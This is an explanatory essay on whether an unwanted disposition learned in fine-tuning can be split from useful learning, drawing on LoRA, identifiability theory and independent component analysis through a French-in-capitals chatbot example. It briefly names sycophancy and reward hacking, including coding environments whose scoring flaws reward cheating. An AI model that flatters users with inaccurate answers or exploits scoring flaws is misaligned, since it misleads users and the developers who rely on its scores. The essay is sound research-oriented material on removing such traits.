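# Can an undesired disposition be separated from what a model usefully learned?

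## What it would mean to separate a disposition from useful learning

Training that teaches a language model something useful can also give it an unwanted habit. Researchers in machine learning and AI safety study whether a developer can remove such a habit, or prevent it from forming, without losing the useful part. *Don't Inoculate Everything*, by Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, illustrates the difficulty with a made-up case in which a developer trains a chatbot on helpful answers that are all in French and all in capital letters, but wants it to learn only the French.

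The usual remedy for bad training data is to discard the bad examples. Here that would leave nothing, because every example that shows the French also shows the capitals. Dymkiewicz and colleagues make the general point that when a wanted and an unwanted trait share the same examples, discarding examples cannot remove only the unwanted one, and clean replacements may be expensive.

Admittedly, a one-line program could put these particular answers into lower case before training starts, because capitals are easy to spot and the correct replacement is obvious. But the capitals are a stand-in for traits that are harder to edit out, such as sycophancy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as the tendency of AI models to flatter or validate their users even when that means giving inaccurate or harmful information. No simple program can turn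 a flattering answer into the honest one the model should have given.

### What training does to a model

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Each weight sets the strength of one connection in the network, and OpenAI's GPT-3 has about 175 billion of them. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training program computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next in real text.

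A gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the penalty would rise if that weight increased slightly. The training program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the penalty, then repeats this with more examples. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, after the model has learned from a large amount of general text.

Suppose the next token in one of the French answers is "BONJOUR". The penalty falls when probability moves to that token from either "Bonjour" or "HELLO". The formula has no separate terms for language and letter case, so each step pushes the weights towards French and capitals together, and the effects accumulate over many steps.

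Their total is the training update. If θ stands for the full list of weights, then

Δ = θ_after − θ_before

A developer who kept both versions of the model can easily compute Δ exactly and subtract all of it, but this gives back the original model, which has not learned to answer in French. It is hard to subtract only the part of Δ responsible for the undesired disposition.

Developers often fine-tune with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning. A network's weights are stored in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes each original matrix W₀ and trains an addition to it, ΔW = BA, called an adapter. If W₀ is m × n, then B is m × r and A is r × n, where r is very small. For a square matrix 12,288 entries wide, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers, while a LoRA adapter with r =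 4 adjusts 98,304. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins.

To look inside such a change, researchers often use singular value decomposition, the tool with which Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compare the two kinds of fine-tuning. It writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how strongly the input points along v, multiplies the result by s, and adds that much of the pattern u to the output. The v's are all at right angles to one another, as are the u's, and the pieces are ordered from largest s to smallest. These pieces are called the singular directions, and an adapter of rank r has at most r of them in each matrix.

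The decomposition orders directions by size and keeps them at right angles, regardless of what each one does to the text, so the arithmetic gives no reason to expect the largest direction to carry the French and the next one the capitals. Even if ΔW is a sum F + C, with F producing the French and C the capitals, (F + X) + (C − X) gives the same ΔW for every matrix X of the same shape, so the right pair can't be identified from ΔW alone. The sum is also an assumption, since neural networks are nonlinear and F and C together may have effects that neither has alone.

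### Which part is the unwanted one

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many inputs. People who test AI systems often call it a propensity, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) contrasts it with a capability, which is what a system can do rather than what it tends to do. The chatbot could presumably write in capitals on request before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning made it do so without being asked. More worrying dispositions include sycophancy, reward hacking (scoring well on a task by exploiting flaws in the scoring) and emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

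Useful learning is the part of the update's effect that the developer wanted. This definition has to depend on the developer's wishes, because a second developer, building a system that prints warning signs in English, could take the same French answers and want the capitals without the French. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on this kind of data in which each trait in turn is the unwanted one. Δ is identical for the two developers, but the wanted and unwanted parts are swapped. Inspecting the weights alone therefore cannot identify the undesired part unless someone also specifies which behavior is unwanted.

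The label may also be a matter of degree. More of a capability does not normally hurt, but Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out that a system can have too much of a propensity as well as too little. They give the example of a choice between a certain $10, an even chance of $30 and a one-in-a-hundred chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5. A reckless system goes for the $500 and an over-cautious one for the sure $10, and both lose by it. Their model gives each task a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and makes the chance of success for a system with propensity t proportional to

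S(a(t − l)) × S(a(u − t)), where S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here a sets how sharply success falls off at the limits l and u. The product is high between them and falls towards zero on either side. If u goes to infinity, the right-hand factor becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the standard curve for a capability, where more is always better. The limits depend on the task, so a level of caution that suits one task can hurt performance on another.

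Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues also observe that some behaviours help in a narrow context but do harm when the model generalises them too widely. A developer may not have decided where to draw the line. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) gives the example of a request to make a model forget how to help with bombs, which could mean withholding only step-by-step instructions or a good deal of chemistry as well. The developer needs a policy on this before applying any method.

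### Data, weights and behaviour

Selective learning is Tan and colleagues' name for the aim of learning useful behaviours from training data without the side effects. A developer can pursue this aim by changing the data, either rewriting the French answers in lower case or adding other examples without capitals. The developer can also target the weights, by finding and subtracting the part of Δ that produces the capitals or by intervening in training so that this part never forms. Or the developer can leave Δ alone and change only the behaviour, with a standing instruction to write in lower case or a filter that converts each output to lower case.

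Removing a disposition from a system's output need not remove it from the model. The filter always produces lower-case French but leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who runs the model without the filter gets the capitals back. For this reason, Yoon and colleagues class filters and prompt changes as controls on a deployed system, not as removal of what the model learned.

The developer also can't count on more training data to solve the problem. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified when it could return many different models that score equally well on fresh data from the same source. Such models can still behave very differently in other settings. The paper compares this to a set of equations with more unknowns than equations, and distinguishes it from cases where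 the data favour the wrong behaviour outright.

The French case has both problems, and adding more French answers in capitals would not solve either. On prompts like those in training, the model that the developer wants scores worse than the one that writes in capitals, because the reference answers are in capitals. The training data also don't determine how the model will write on unfamiliar prompts, because a model that uses capitals everywhere and one that uses them only on familiar kinds of question fit the examples equally well.

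### What would count as success

Clean separation means removing the disposition on all inputs, including untested ones, while keeping the useful learning and changing nothing else. The result should also survive further training. Testing covers a finite number of prompts, so it cannot completely establish that a separation meets this standard.

Researchers in model editing, who make targeted changes to what a trained model outputs, have similar criteria. *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) lists reliability, generalization and locality. An edit is reliable if it works on the case it was meant for, and it generalizes if it also works on equivalent inputs, such as rewordings. It is local if the model's answers to unrelated inputs stay the same. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) gives the same three criteria for edits to a model's knowledge.

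Checking that unrelated inputs are unaffected works better for a correction to a single fact than for the removal of a disposition. Most inputs fall outside the scope of one fact, but a habit of writing in capitals affects nearly every answer, which leaves hardly any unrelated inputs to check. Removing the habit has to leave everything else about those same answers unchanged, including their language (French, for example), correctness and tone.

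Checking whether a disposition has been separated from useful learning requires a point of comparison. Machine unlearning, which tries to undo the effect of chosen training data, has a clear one. For a training set D and a portion F to forget, Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods whose result is indistinguishable, exactly or approximately, from a model trained from scratch on D without F. Because training involves chance, the formal definition applies to distributions of models, and the distance between the two distributions must be at most some tolerance τ.

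This reference is useless for the fine-tuning data in the French case, because F is the whole set and a chatbot retrained without it never learns to answer in French. A better comparison is the model that the developer would have got from the same answers in lower case. Somebody can train that model to check whether the capitals were removed correctly, but the equivalent data for sycophancy may not exist. The developer then has to judge the result without knowing quite what it should look like.

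Whether a removal survives further training is a separate question. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), which is about removing capabilities, uses a model that never learned the unwanted capability as its gold standard. It tests the altered model by retraining it on the unwanted material at several learning rates and recording the highest performance it regains, on the reasoning that a capability that was only suppressed should return easily.

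Any chatbot will learn to answer in capitals if trained to, so the test for a disposition should compare whether the altered model picks up the habit faster than the model trained on lower-case answers would. If it does, some of the old training probably remains. A clean separation should remove the habit but leave the ability to write in capitals on request.

### What no amount of data can settle

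In statistics, identifiability concerns whether data could ever reveal a hidden quantity. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) uses "model" to mean a description of how data arise from some parameters. Such a model is identifiable if two different settings of the parameters never give the same distribution of observations.

In their example, a computer simulates a coin toss by drawing a number z from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then reporting heads if z is zero or more and tails otherwise. An observer sees only the heads and tails. The chance of heads is Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so only the ratio of the two parameters affects the results. The coin lands heads about 69% of the time with μ = 1 and σ = 2, and exactly as often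 with μ = 5 and σ = 10. A billion tosses would give a very precise estimate of the ratio but would not determine the value of either parameter.

Hyvärinen and colleagues stress that identifiability is a property of the model, not of the estimation method. A better algorithm therefore can't help the observer of the coin, though a different kind of observation can. Suppose the computer also reports whether z is at least 1, which happens with probability Φ((μ − 1)/σ). The two frequencies then give μ/σ and (μ − 1)/σ. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 1/σ, which gives σ and then μ.

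Some ambiguities are also harmless. Predicting the next toss of the original coin requires only the ratio, and researchers who recover hidden signals usually do not mind if the scale of each signal stays unknown.

The claim that no method can make this separation needs different evidence from the claim that no method has done it yet. A failed attempt to split an update is evidence only against the method that failed, on the models and data it used. A proof of non-identifiability rules out every method that relies on the same observations and assumptions, but other observations might still make the separation possible. A proof of identifiability shows that unlimited data would determine the answer, but it doesn't by itself give a procedure for finding it.

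Applying any of this to trained models is an inference. The definition concerns distributions of observations, whereas a training update is one fixed list of numbers. The pairs F + X and C − X resemble the coin's μ and σ, but that resemblance doesn't prove anything about neural networks. A developer also has more to work with than Δ, including the training examples and the original model. They can run the original or the updated model on any input, and can train again on altered data. Any of these might do for an update what the extra threshold does for the coin.

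## What the theory of linear mixtures proves

Signal processing researchers worked on a similar problem long before language models existed. In their standard example, several people talk at a party while several microphones record the room. Each microphone picks up all the voices at different volumes, and the task is to recover each voice without knowing where each person stood.

Independent component analysis, or ICA, describes the recordings as

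x = As

The vector s lists the sources, here the sound each person is making at one instant. The vector x lists what the microphones pick up at that instant, and the mixing matrix A holds the loudness of each person at each microphone. The basic version that Hyvärinen and colleagues review has as many microphones as people, an invertible A and no noise in the recordings. The sources are also independent, so knowing one voice gives no information about the others. The listener has only x, so the problem is to find A and then compute s = A⁻¹x.

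The listener cannot recover the voices' volumes, signs or order from the recordings. If one voice doubles in volume and its column of A halves, every recording stays the same. The recordings also stay the same if both signs are reversed or the speakers are listed in a different order. These ambiguities are harmless to the listener, since a voice at the wrong volume is still recognisable.

### The rotation that correlations leave open

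Correlations between the microphones only partly determine A. Two recordings give three numbers (two variances and a covariance), but A has four entries. Whitening recombines the recordings so that they are uncorrelated and each has variance one. This uses all three numbers and leaves one unknown, an angle of rotation. With ten recordings, there are 55 such numbers for 100 entries.

If the sources are Gaussian, meaning that each follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, the data contain no further clue to the angle. Two independent Gaussian sources with mean zero and variance one have the joint density

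p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2)

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotation doesn't change distances, so the rotated pair has exactly the same distribution, and its members are independent too. The listener could record forever without finding out which pair was the real one.

Suppose instead that each source is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the mixing does nothing, the observations fall on the four corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). If the mixing rotates everything by 45 degrees, they fall on (√2, 0), (−√2, 0), (0, √2) and (0, −√2). In both cases each coordinate has mean zero and variance one, and the covariance is zero. An analyst could not tell the two cases apart from correlations alone, but could from a plot of the points. In the rotated version, the coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, because whenever one is √2 the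 other must be 0.

An analyst can measure the difference with excess kurtosis. For a variable with mean zero and variance one, this is the average of its fourth power minus 3, and it is zero for a Gaussian. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, proves that for independent sources of this kind, and weights with w₁² + w₂² = 1,

kurt(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂) = w₁⁴ kurt(s₁) + w₂⁴ kurt(s₂)

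Each ±1 source has an excess kurtosis of 1 − 3 = −2. After a 45-degree rotation, both w's are 1/√2 in size, so the formula gives −2/4 − 2/4 = −1. The analyst can therefore rotate the whitened data until the kurtosis is as far from zero as possible, which lines the axes up with the sources. For Gaussian sources, the kurtosis is zero at every angle.

### The result of Darmois, Skitovich and Comon

The underlying theorem doesn't depend on kurtosis. Darmois and Skitovich proved in the early 1950s that if two linear combinations of independent variables are themselves independent, then any variable that appears in both must be Gaussian. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, state this theorem and the result Pierre Comon derived from it in 1994. Comon's result is that, for an invertible A and independent, non-constant sources, A is identifiable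 up to order, sign and scale if and only if at most one source is Gaussian.

One theorem follows from the other in a few steps. Any rival set of independent sources for the same recordings must consist of linear combinations of the true sources. If the true sources are all non-Gaussian, none of them can contribute to two rivals, so each rival is a rescaled true source. The result still holds if one source is Gaussian, because rotating sources into new independent ones requires at least two Gaussians.

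If several sources are Gaussian, the columns of A that belong to the non-Gaussian sources are still identifiable, and only the Gaussian sources stay mixed together.

### What counts as a sample

Applying these theorems to training is an inference, and it depends on choosing something to play the part of x.

A single training update isn't enough to separate traits, because it can be split into two parts in infinitely many ways. In a model with only two weights, a change of (3, 2) could be (3, 0) + (0, 2) or (1, 2) + (2, 0). ICA needs many observations that share the same A. The natural reading is that each column of A is the direction in which one trait moves the weights, and s is the amount of each trait in an observation.

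One option is to use per-example gradients, all computed at the same weights. Ten thousand training answers then give ten thousand observations with modest compute. But an example's gradient at one point in training isn't the change that the model ends up with after many steps. The updates from many complete training runs would be closer to what the developer cares about, though each observation requires a whole run.

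The developer could also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intervals during one run, and use the differences between them. Successive differences are not independent draws, because each stretch of training starts where the last one ended. Separation may still be possible, since Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that linear mixtures of time series can also be separated using either the correlation of each source with its own past or changes in the sources' statistics over time. A worse problem is that the gradients depend on the current weights, so the directions in A may drift during training.

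A single gradient can even provide many mixtures. *Cocktail Party Attack* (Kariyappa, Guo and colleagues, 2022) used this to show that sharing gradients can leak private data. In a fully connected layer, each neuron's gradient is a weighted sum of the inputs in the batch. The attack treats the neurons as microphones, the training images as speakers and the pixel positions as moments in time. ICA, with added assumptions such as the smoothness of images, recovered recognisable pictures from batches of up to 1,024 images.

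The recovered components were training inputs, though, not habits the network had learned from them. ICA tries to recover the independent signals that generated a table of numbers, and how the analyst lays out the table determines what those signals could be. Sycophancy is not guaranteed to be one of the signals behind a table of weight changes.

Other ways of splitting a single update have the same problem. *W2T* (2026) notes that many different pairs of LoRA matrices give the same update, so it converts each adapter to a standard form. This makes adapters comparable, but it doesn't show that the pieces correspond to behaviours.

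*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) considers stacking the updates of all layers into a three-way table. Under mild conditions, such a table splits into simple pieces in only one way, apart from the order and scale of the pieces. The paper leaves open whether this would make the updates easier to interpret.

### Whether the assumptions hold for training

Independence is the assumption most obviously at risk. In the case of the French chatbot, if every example that pushes harder towards French also pushes proportionally harder towards capitals, then s₂ = cs₁ for some constant c, and

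x = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ = (a₁ + ca₂)s₁

where a₁ and a₂ are the two columns of A. Only the combined direction a₁ + ca₂ ever shows up, and ICA would return "French in capitals" as a single component. If instead every example pushed towards capitals by exactly the same amount, the capitals would be part of the average gradient. ICA subtracts the average before it starts, so it would not find them at all.

Separation can sometimes work even when the sources are mildly dependent. In *Beyond independent component analysis*, Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025) find that pairwise mean independence is generally enough, which requires only that knowing one source doesn't change the expected value of another. For example, long answers might change the weights more than short ones, whatever they teach. The sources would then tend to be large at the same time, but if the direction of each change is still random,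 knowing one source doesn't change the expected value of another, and separation can still work.

This relaxation requires stricter conditions on the shape of the sources' distributions. The two ±1 sources above would fail these conditions on third- and fourth-order statistics, since both are symmetric and have the same kurtosis.

Ribot and colleagues also prove that mean independence cannot be relaxed further. If it fails for even one pair, A is generally unidentifiable from the cumulants of any single order (cumulants are the statistics from which kurtosis is calculated). Traits that occur together in training data will often break the condition. If flattering answers are warmer on average than honest ones, knowing how much an example teaches flattery changes the expected amount of warmth.

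A developer could make the traits independent by deciding separately and at random whether to include each trait in each example. For the chatbot, the developer would need French answers in lower case, and with enough of those could simply train on them.

Linearity is a reasonable approximation for small changes. Gradients at fixed weights add exactly across examples, but the examples' effects no longer do once a long training run has moved the weights. Separating nonlinear mixtures requires a different theory and more information than the observations alone.

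The requirement of no more sources than dimensions can be hard to meet even in a model with billions of weights, because the updates from fifty runs span at most fifty dimensions, and an analyst who wants reliable statistics will usually compress them further. Wang and Seigal show that a typical mixing matrix can still be identifiable when sources outnumber dimensions, with up to 45 sources in ten dimensions if at most one is Gaussian. However, the sources themselves cannot be recovered in this case.

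For example, suppose three traits move the weights along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the developer knows these directions. The update (3, 2) could contain the traits in amounts 3, 2 and 0, or 2, 1 and 1, or 1, 0 and 2. The developer would therefore know which direction to subtract but not how much.

Non-Gaussianity depends heavily on what counts as one sample. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent contributions tends towards a Gaussian. For a sum of n independent examples with equal weights, Forré's formula divides the kurtosis by n, so a trait with kurtosis −2 in single examples would have kurtosis −0.002 in updates that each sum over a thousand examples. This is a reason to use per-example gradients as samples rather than whole runs, unless the developer deliberately varies the mix of data from run to run.

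Rare traits should be easier to detect. If a trait is absent from 99% of examples and pushes by +a or −a, equally often, in the remaining 1%, its excess kurtosis is 1/0.01 − 3 = 97.

This idea has some empirical support, though not for weights. *ICA Lens* (2026) applies ICA to a language model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. The intuition is that many interpretable directions respond only to certain tokens, so they should look less Gaussian than random directions. The paper reports that researchers had underestimated ICA for this purpose because earlier attempts often used standard implementations that are brittle on such data.

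### A theorem about trained weights

The closest result to an identifiability theorem for weight updates comes from Salehi, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Task Mixtures to Specialized Experts*. They study many clients who each fine-tune a shared model on their own mixture of tasks. Under a squared-error penalty, with a frozen network supplying the same kind of features for every task, they prove that the best weights for a mixture are

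θ = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + …

where θ₁, θ₂ and so on are the best weights for each task alone, and the α's are the tasks' shares of the data. So here linearity is a theorem, at least in this simplified setting. For the −log p penalty that language models use, the formula is only approximate, and the error depends on how differently the penalty curves around its minimum from task to task.

The recovery method uses geometry and doesn't need non-Gaussian sources. Suppose the best weights for two tasks are (5, 0) and (0, 5). A client with 60% of its data from the first task ends up at (3, 2), and one with 40% ends up at (2, 3). Someone who saw only these two results could not recover the tasks' weights, because (4, 1) and (1, 4), mixed in different shares, would give the same results. Salehi and colleagues prove that this happens in general when every client's data are well mixed.

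The theory also proves that a search over weighted averages of the clients' models nearly recovers the best weights for each task if each task has some client whose data come almost entirely from it, and if labelled examples of every task are available. The error is at most proportional to how impure those clients' data are.

In a test with six language-understanding tasks and ten clients, a practical version of the method reached 82.65% accuracy, compared with 79.75% for the best alternative. This is evidence that the approach helps with mixed tasks, but the experiment did not test whether it can remove an unwanted habit.

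The theorem also doesn't apply to the French chatbot. It assumes that each example comes from one of several tasks, but every answer in the chatbot's training data teaches both French and capitals, so the whole dataset would count as a single task.

Other recent work on identifiability in neural networks addresses different questions. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) studies networks whose units output zero for any negative input. It proves that most of these networks have weight settings that are determined by the network's input–output function, up to reordering and rescaling the units. This result doesn't help a developer split an update, because the developer already has the weights.

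In *The Ups and Downs of Backprop Weights*, Chindemi and Grewe (2026) argue that ordinary training does not tie each function a network performs to its own identifiable set of weights. They propose testing for such a link by disabling the set, which should impair that function and leave unrelated ones largely intact. They also suggest network designs that might pass this test. They argue for this link as a research goal, and no theorem yet seems to show that an ordinary language model's update has an identifiable split into dispositions and useful learning.

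### Components without names

Even if ICA worked perfectly on training updates, it would return a list of unlabeled directions. Salehi and colleagues prove a version of this for their own setting. If a method receives no information about which task is which, its worst-case error is at least half the largest distance between any two tasks' best weights. This holds even with perfectly pure clients and unlimited data, because swapping the names of the tasks changes nothing the method can observe.

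ICA also doesn't determine the sign of a component, so a developer who subtracted one to remove the capitals might push the model further towards them. Kariyappa and colleagues could resolve this easily by looking at a recovered picture and its negative to see which was right. A direction in weight space can't be checked by eye, so the developer has to add it to the model and examine the outputs, or measure its effect on labelled examples. The labelled set may not need to be large, since Salehi and colleagues' method kept its advantage with only 100 examples per task.

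Labels of this kind identify what a component does. Whether it counts as harmful still depends on what the developer wanted.

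## Why nonlinear mixtures need extra information

Long training runs break the assumption of linearity. The general version of the separation problem replaces the matrix A with a mixing function f:

x = f(s)

Here f can be any smooth, invertible function, and the analyst knows neither f nor the sources. For training, s could represent how much of each trait the model learns in a run, x the resulting weight change, and f the training process. This reading is an inference, as it was in the linear case.

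With nonlinear mixtures, more ambiguities count as harmless. If s₁ and s₂ are independent, then so are s₁³ and s₂³, so the analyst can at best recover each source up to some stretching of its scale. A developer could then rank runs by how much flattery the model learned in each (possibly in reverse order), but couldn't say how much more it learned in one than in another. That might be tolerable, but nonlinear mixtures also have a much worse ambiguity.

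### Independent signals that are not the sources

In 1999, Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved that independence alone cannot determine the sources of a nonlinear mixture. They used a construction by Darmois that turns any two continuous observed variables into independent ones:

1. Replace x₁ with y₁ = F(x₁), the fraction of all observations whose first value is no larger than x₁.
2. Replace x₂ with y₂ = F(x₂ | x₁), the same kind of fraction for the second value, but counting only observations that share the same x₁.

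Because y₂ is a rank within its own group, it is evenly spread between 0 and 1 whatever the value of x₁, and is therefore independent of y₁. With more variables, the analyst ranks each one among the observations that have the same values for all the earlier ones.

These steps never use the true sources. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) points out that the outputs are independent even if the sources were not.

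For example, suppose that s₁ and s₂ are the amounts of French and capitals that different runs teach. They are independent, and each follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The analyst observes their sum x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and their difference x₂ = s₁ − s₂. For a given sum, the difference is equally likely to fall anywhere between −x₁ and x₁, so the construction gives

y₁ = 1 − (1 + x₁)e^(−x₁)

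y₂ = (x₁ + x₂)/(2x₁) = s₁/(s₁ + s₂)

The first output, y₁, depends only on the total amount taught, and the second, y₂, is the French share of that total. The outputs are independent, but neither is a source, since teaching more capitals changes both. A run with one unit of French and three of capitals has y₁ ≈ 0.91 and y₂ = 0.25.

This mixture is linear, and linear ICA would separate it correctly. The total and the share become an alternative answer only when the analyst also allows nonlinear unmixing.

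The shape of the distributions can't rule out the rival pair. The function −log(1 − y) turns an evenly spread variable y into an exponential one, so the rival pair can have exactly the same distribution as the true sources. For the run above, the rival amounts would be about 2.39 and 0.29 instead of 1 and 3. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that the analyst can match any source distributions this way, and can produce endless further rivals by transforming the data before starting.

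A second argument starts from a correct answer and scrambles it. Gresele and colleagues describe a recipe that converts each source to a Gaussian by matching ranks, rotates the Gaussians, and converts the results back:

s → F_s⁻¹(Φ(R Φ⁻¹(F_s(s))))

F_s applies each source's cumulative distribution function, Φ is the standard Gaussian equivalent, and R is a rotation. Rotating independent standard Gaussians doesn't change their joint distribution, so the scrambled sources have the same distribution as the originals. If both sources are evenly spread between 0 and 1, for example, a 45-degree rotation sends the pair (0.9, 0.5) to about (0.82, 0.82). Changing f to compensate leaves the observations unchanged.

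Non-Gaussian sources remove the ambiguity about rotation in linear mixtures, but not in nonlinear ones, because a nonlinear function can make any continuous sources Gaussian, rotate them and undo the change. In 2026, Forré still described the general nonlinear model as never identifiable. If a developer ran a nonlinear separation method on weight changes and got independent components, their independence alone would therefore be no reason to think they were traits.

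### An experiment with more than 12,000 models

In the 2010s, many researchers hoped that neural networks would find meaningful factors in unlabelled data, which they called disentanglement. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. For any two or more independent sources with a density, infinitely many invertible functions preserve the joint distribution but make every output depend on every source. A method that has only the observations cannot tell the original sources from the mixed ones.

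Locatello and colleagues also tested six existing methods, all variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. Each number was meant to correspond to one factor, such as an object's shape or position. They trained every variant on seven sets of simple images with known factors, using six settings of its main penalty and 50 random seeds per setting.

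On average, the choice of variant explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Variant and penalty setting together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. With a lucky seed, a model with a bad setting often scored higher than a model with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

The lucky runs also could not be identified without labels, because scores that need no labels, such as the error in rebuilding the pictures, did not reliably track disentanglement. Using labels to choose the best settings and then training with a new seed produced a model that matched or beat a randomly chosen one 80.7% of the time on the same data set and measure. On a different data set, this fell to 59.3%.

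These were small image models, so the percentages are weak evidence about language models. The theorem is more general, but it does not rule out success when the data have special structure that the method is built to use. Much of the theory since then has been about what structure would be enough.

### Order in time

Darmois's construction treats the observations as unordered draws from one distribution. If they instead form a time series, with x(t) = f(s(t)), the recovered sources must also be independent of each other across time. For example, one person's voice now must give no information about another's voice a second ago. This requirement often rules out false solutions whose components are independent at any single moment.

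Hyvärinen and Morioka proved in 2017 that dependence over time can be enough to identify the sources of a nonlinear mixture, except for their order and an invertible rescaling of each one. Each source must depend on its own past strongly enough and in a sufficiently non-Gaussian way. Their method trains a network to distinguish real pairs of consecutive observations from pairs whose second member comes from a random time. With unlimited data, the network's hidden layer recovers the sources, even if they have identical distributions.

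An earlier theorem by Hyvärinen and colleagues, from 2016, uses changes in the sources' distributions over time. The analyst divides the series into known segments and trains a network to tell which segment an observation came from. Hyvärinen and colleagues caution that this may recover less, and in the simplest models only the square of each source. If the source were a disposition to flatter, the analyst could tell from its square that a stretch of training had affected flattery, but not whether it had increased or reduced it.

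The differences between saved checkpoints could supply the time order. It is doubtful that the theorems would apply, because they assume that f stays the same throughout the series, so drift during training is as much a problem here as in the linear case. The theorems also assume unlimited data, and a run yields far fewer checkpoints than that. Hyvärinen, in *Publications*, lists later methods that estimate the segments from the data or need only the temporal structure. With these, the developer wouldn't have to mark the phases of training, but f could still drift.

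### A label that shifts the sources

The segment number is really just a label attached to each observation, and other labels can do the same job. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, proved a theorem for any observed auxiliary variable u, such as a class label or the text that accompanies an image. The sources may be dependent overall, but must be independent once u is known:

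log p(s | u) = q₁(s₁, u) + q₂(s₂, u) + …

The auxiliary variable u must also change the sources' distributions in sufficiently varied ways, while f stays the same for every value of u. Under these conditions, and with unlimited data, a network trained to tell real pairs (x, u) from pairs with shuffled values of u recovers the sources, but their order and an invertible transformation of each one remain undetermined.

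Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch a proof for a simple case that makes clear why the label helps. Suppose u affects each source's log density only through one coefficient, λᵢ(u), which multiplies a fixed function Tᵢ(sᵢ). The log density of an observation x is then a sum of terms for the sources that produced it, plus a term for how much f stretches space at that point. The stretching term is unknown, but it is the same for every label. Subtracting the log density under a reference label u₀ therefore removes it:

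log p(x | u) − log p(x | u₀) = α₁(u)T₁(s₁) + α₂(u)T₂(s₂) + constant

where αᵢ(u) = λᵢ(u) − λᵢ(u₀). The analyst can estimate the left-hand side from data, and every further label gives another equation in the same T₁ and T₂.

Let source 1 be the useful learning, source 2 the disposition and u the data set that an observation came from. Compared with a reference data set, suppose one data set has shifts of α = (1, 2) and another has α = (2, 1). Leaving out the constants, the two differences are

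D₁ = T₁ + 2T₂

D₂ = 2T₁ + T₂

so T₁ = (2D₂ − D₁)/3. In practice the analyst doesn't know the α's either, so the argument shows only that T₁ and T₂ are some linear combination of D₁ and D₂. Linear ICA can finish the separation if the sources are also independent overall.

Now suppose the shifts are (1, 1) and (2, 2). The second difference is twice the first, and both contain only the sum T₁ + T₂. The same happens whenever the label shifts the disposition and the useful learning in a fixed proportion, however many data sets the developer collects. An auxiliary variable is useful only if that proportion varies.

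A learning-rate schedule, which makes training steps larger or smaller over time, would probably fail as a label. If it scales every trait's contribution by the same factor, the resulting differences between training phases don't help distinguish flattery from mathematics.

With one coefficient per source, the argument also needs one more label than there are sources. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem et al., 2019) extends this approach and also covers noisy data with fewer sources than observed variables. For n sources with k coefficients each, its theorem needs nk + 1 distinct values of the label u, with shifts that are not combinations of one another. A Gaussian source whose mean and variance both depend on the label has k = 2, so two such sources need five values. A hundred traits with two coefficients each would need 201. The theorem of Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner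 needs 2n + 1 values, the same number as when k = 2.

### What could serve as the label in training

The most natural choice of extra information is probably the data set or annotator behind each example. Some annotators may write more flattering answers than others, while the difficulty of the mathematics varies separately. But data sets also differ in topic, length and style. Each of these differences either counts as another source, which raises the number of labels required, or changes f itself, which the theorem does not allow.

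In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trying tasks and receiving scores, the label could identify the training environment. Some coding environments have scoring flaws that are easier to exploit than others, so reward hacking and programming skill might shift differently across environments. But a flaw that rewards cheating may also reduce how much programming the model learns, so the two could be dependent even within a single environment.

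A third possibility is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. A developer could train on the same answers under several prompts, some of which ask for flattery. This gives the developer close control over the label, but a prompt affects the network's internal activity on every later token. It may therefore change how the useful learning moves the weights, as well as how much flattery the model learns.

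None of these labels would let us separate the chatbot's use of French from its use of capitals if every answer still pushed it towards both in fixed proportion, because the two sources would not be independent given the label.

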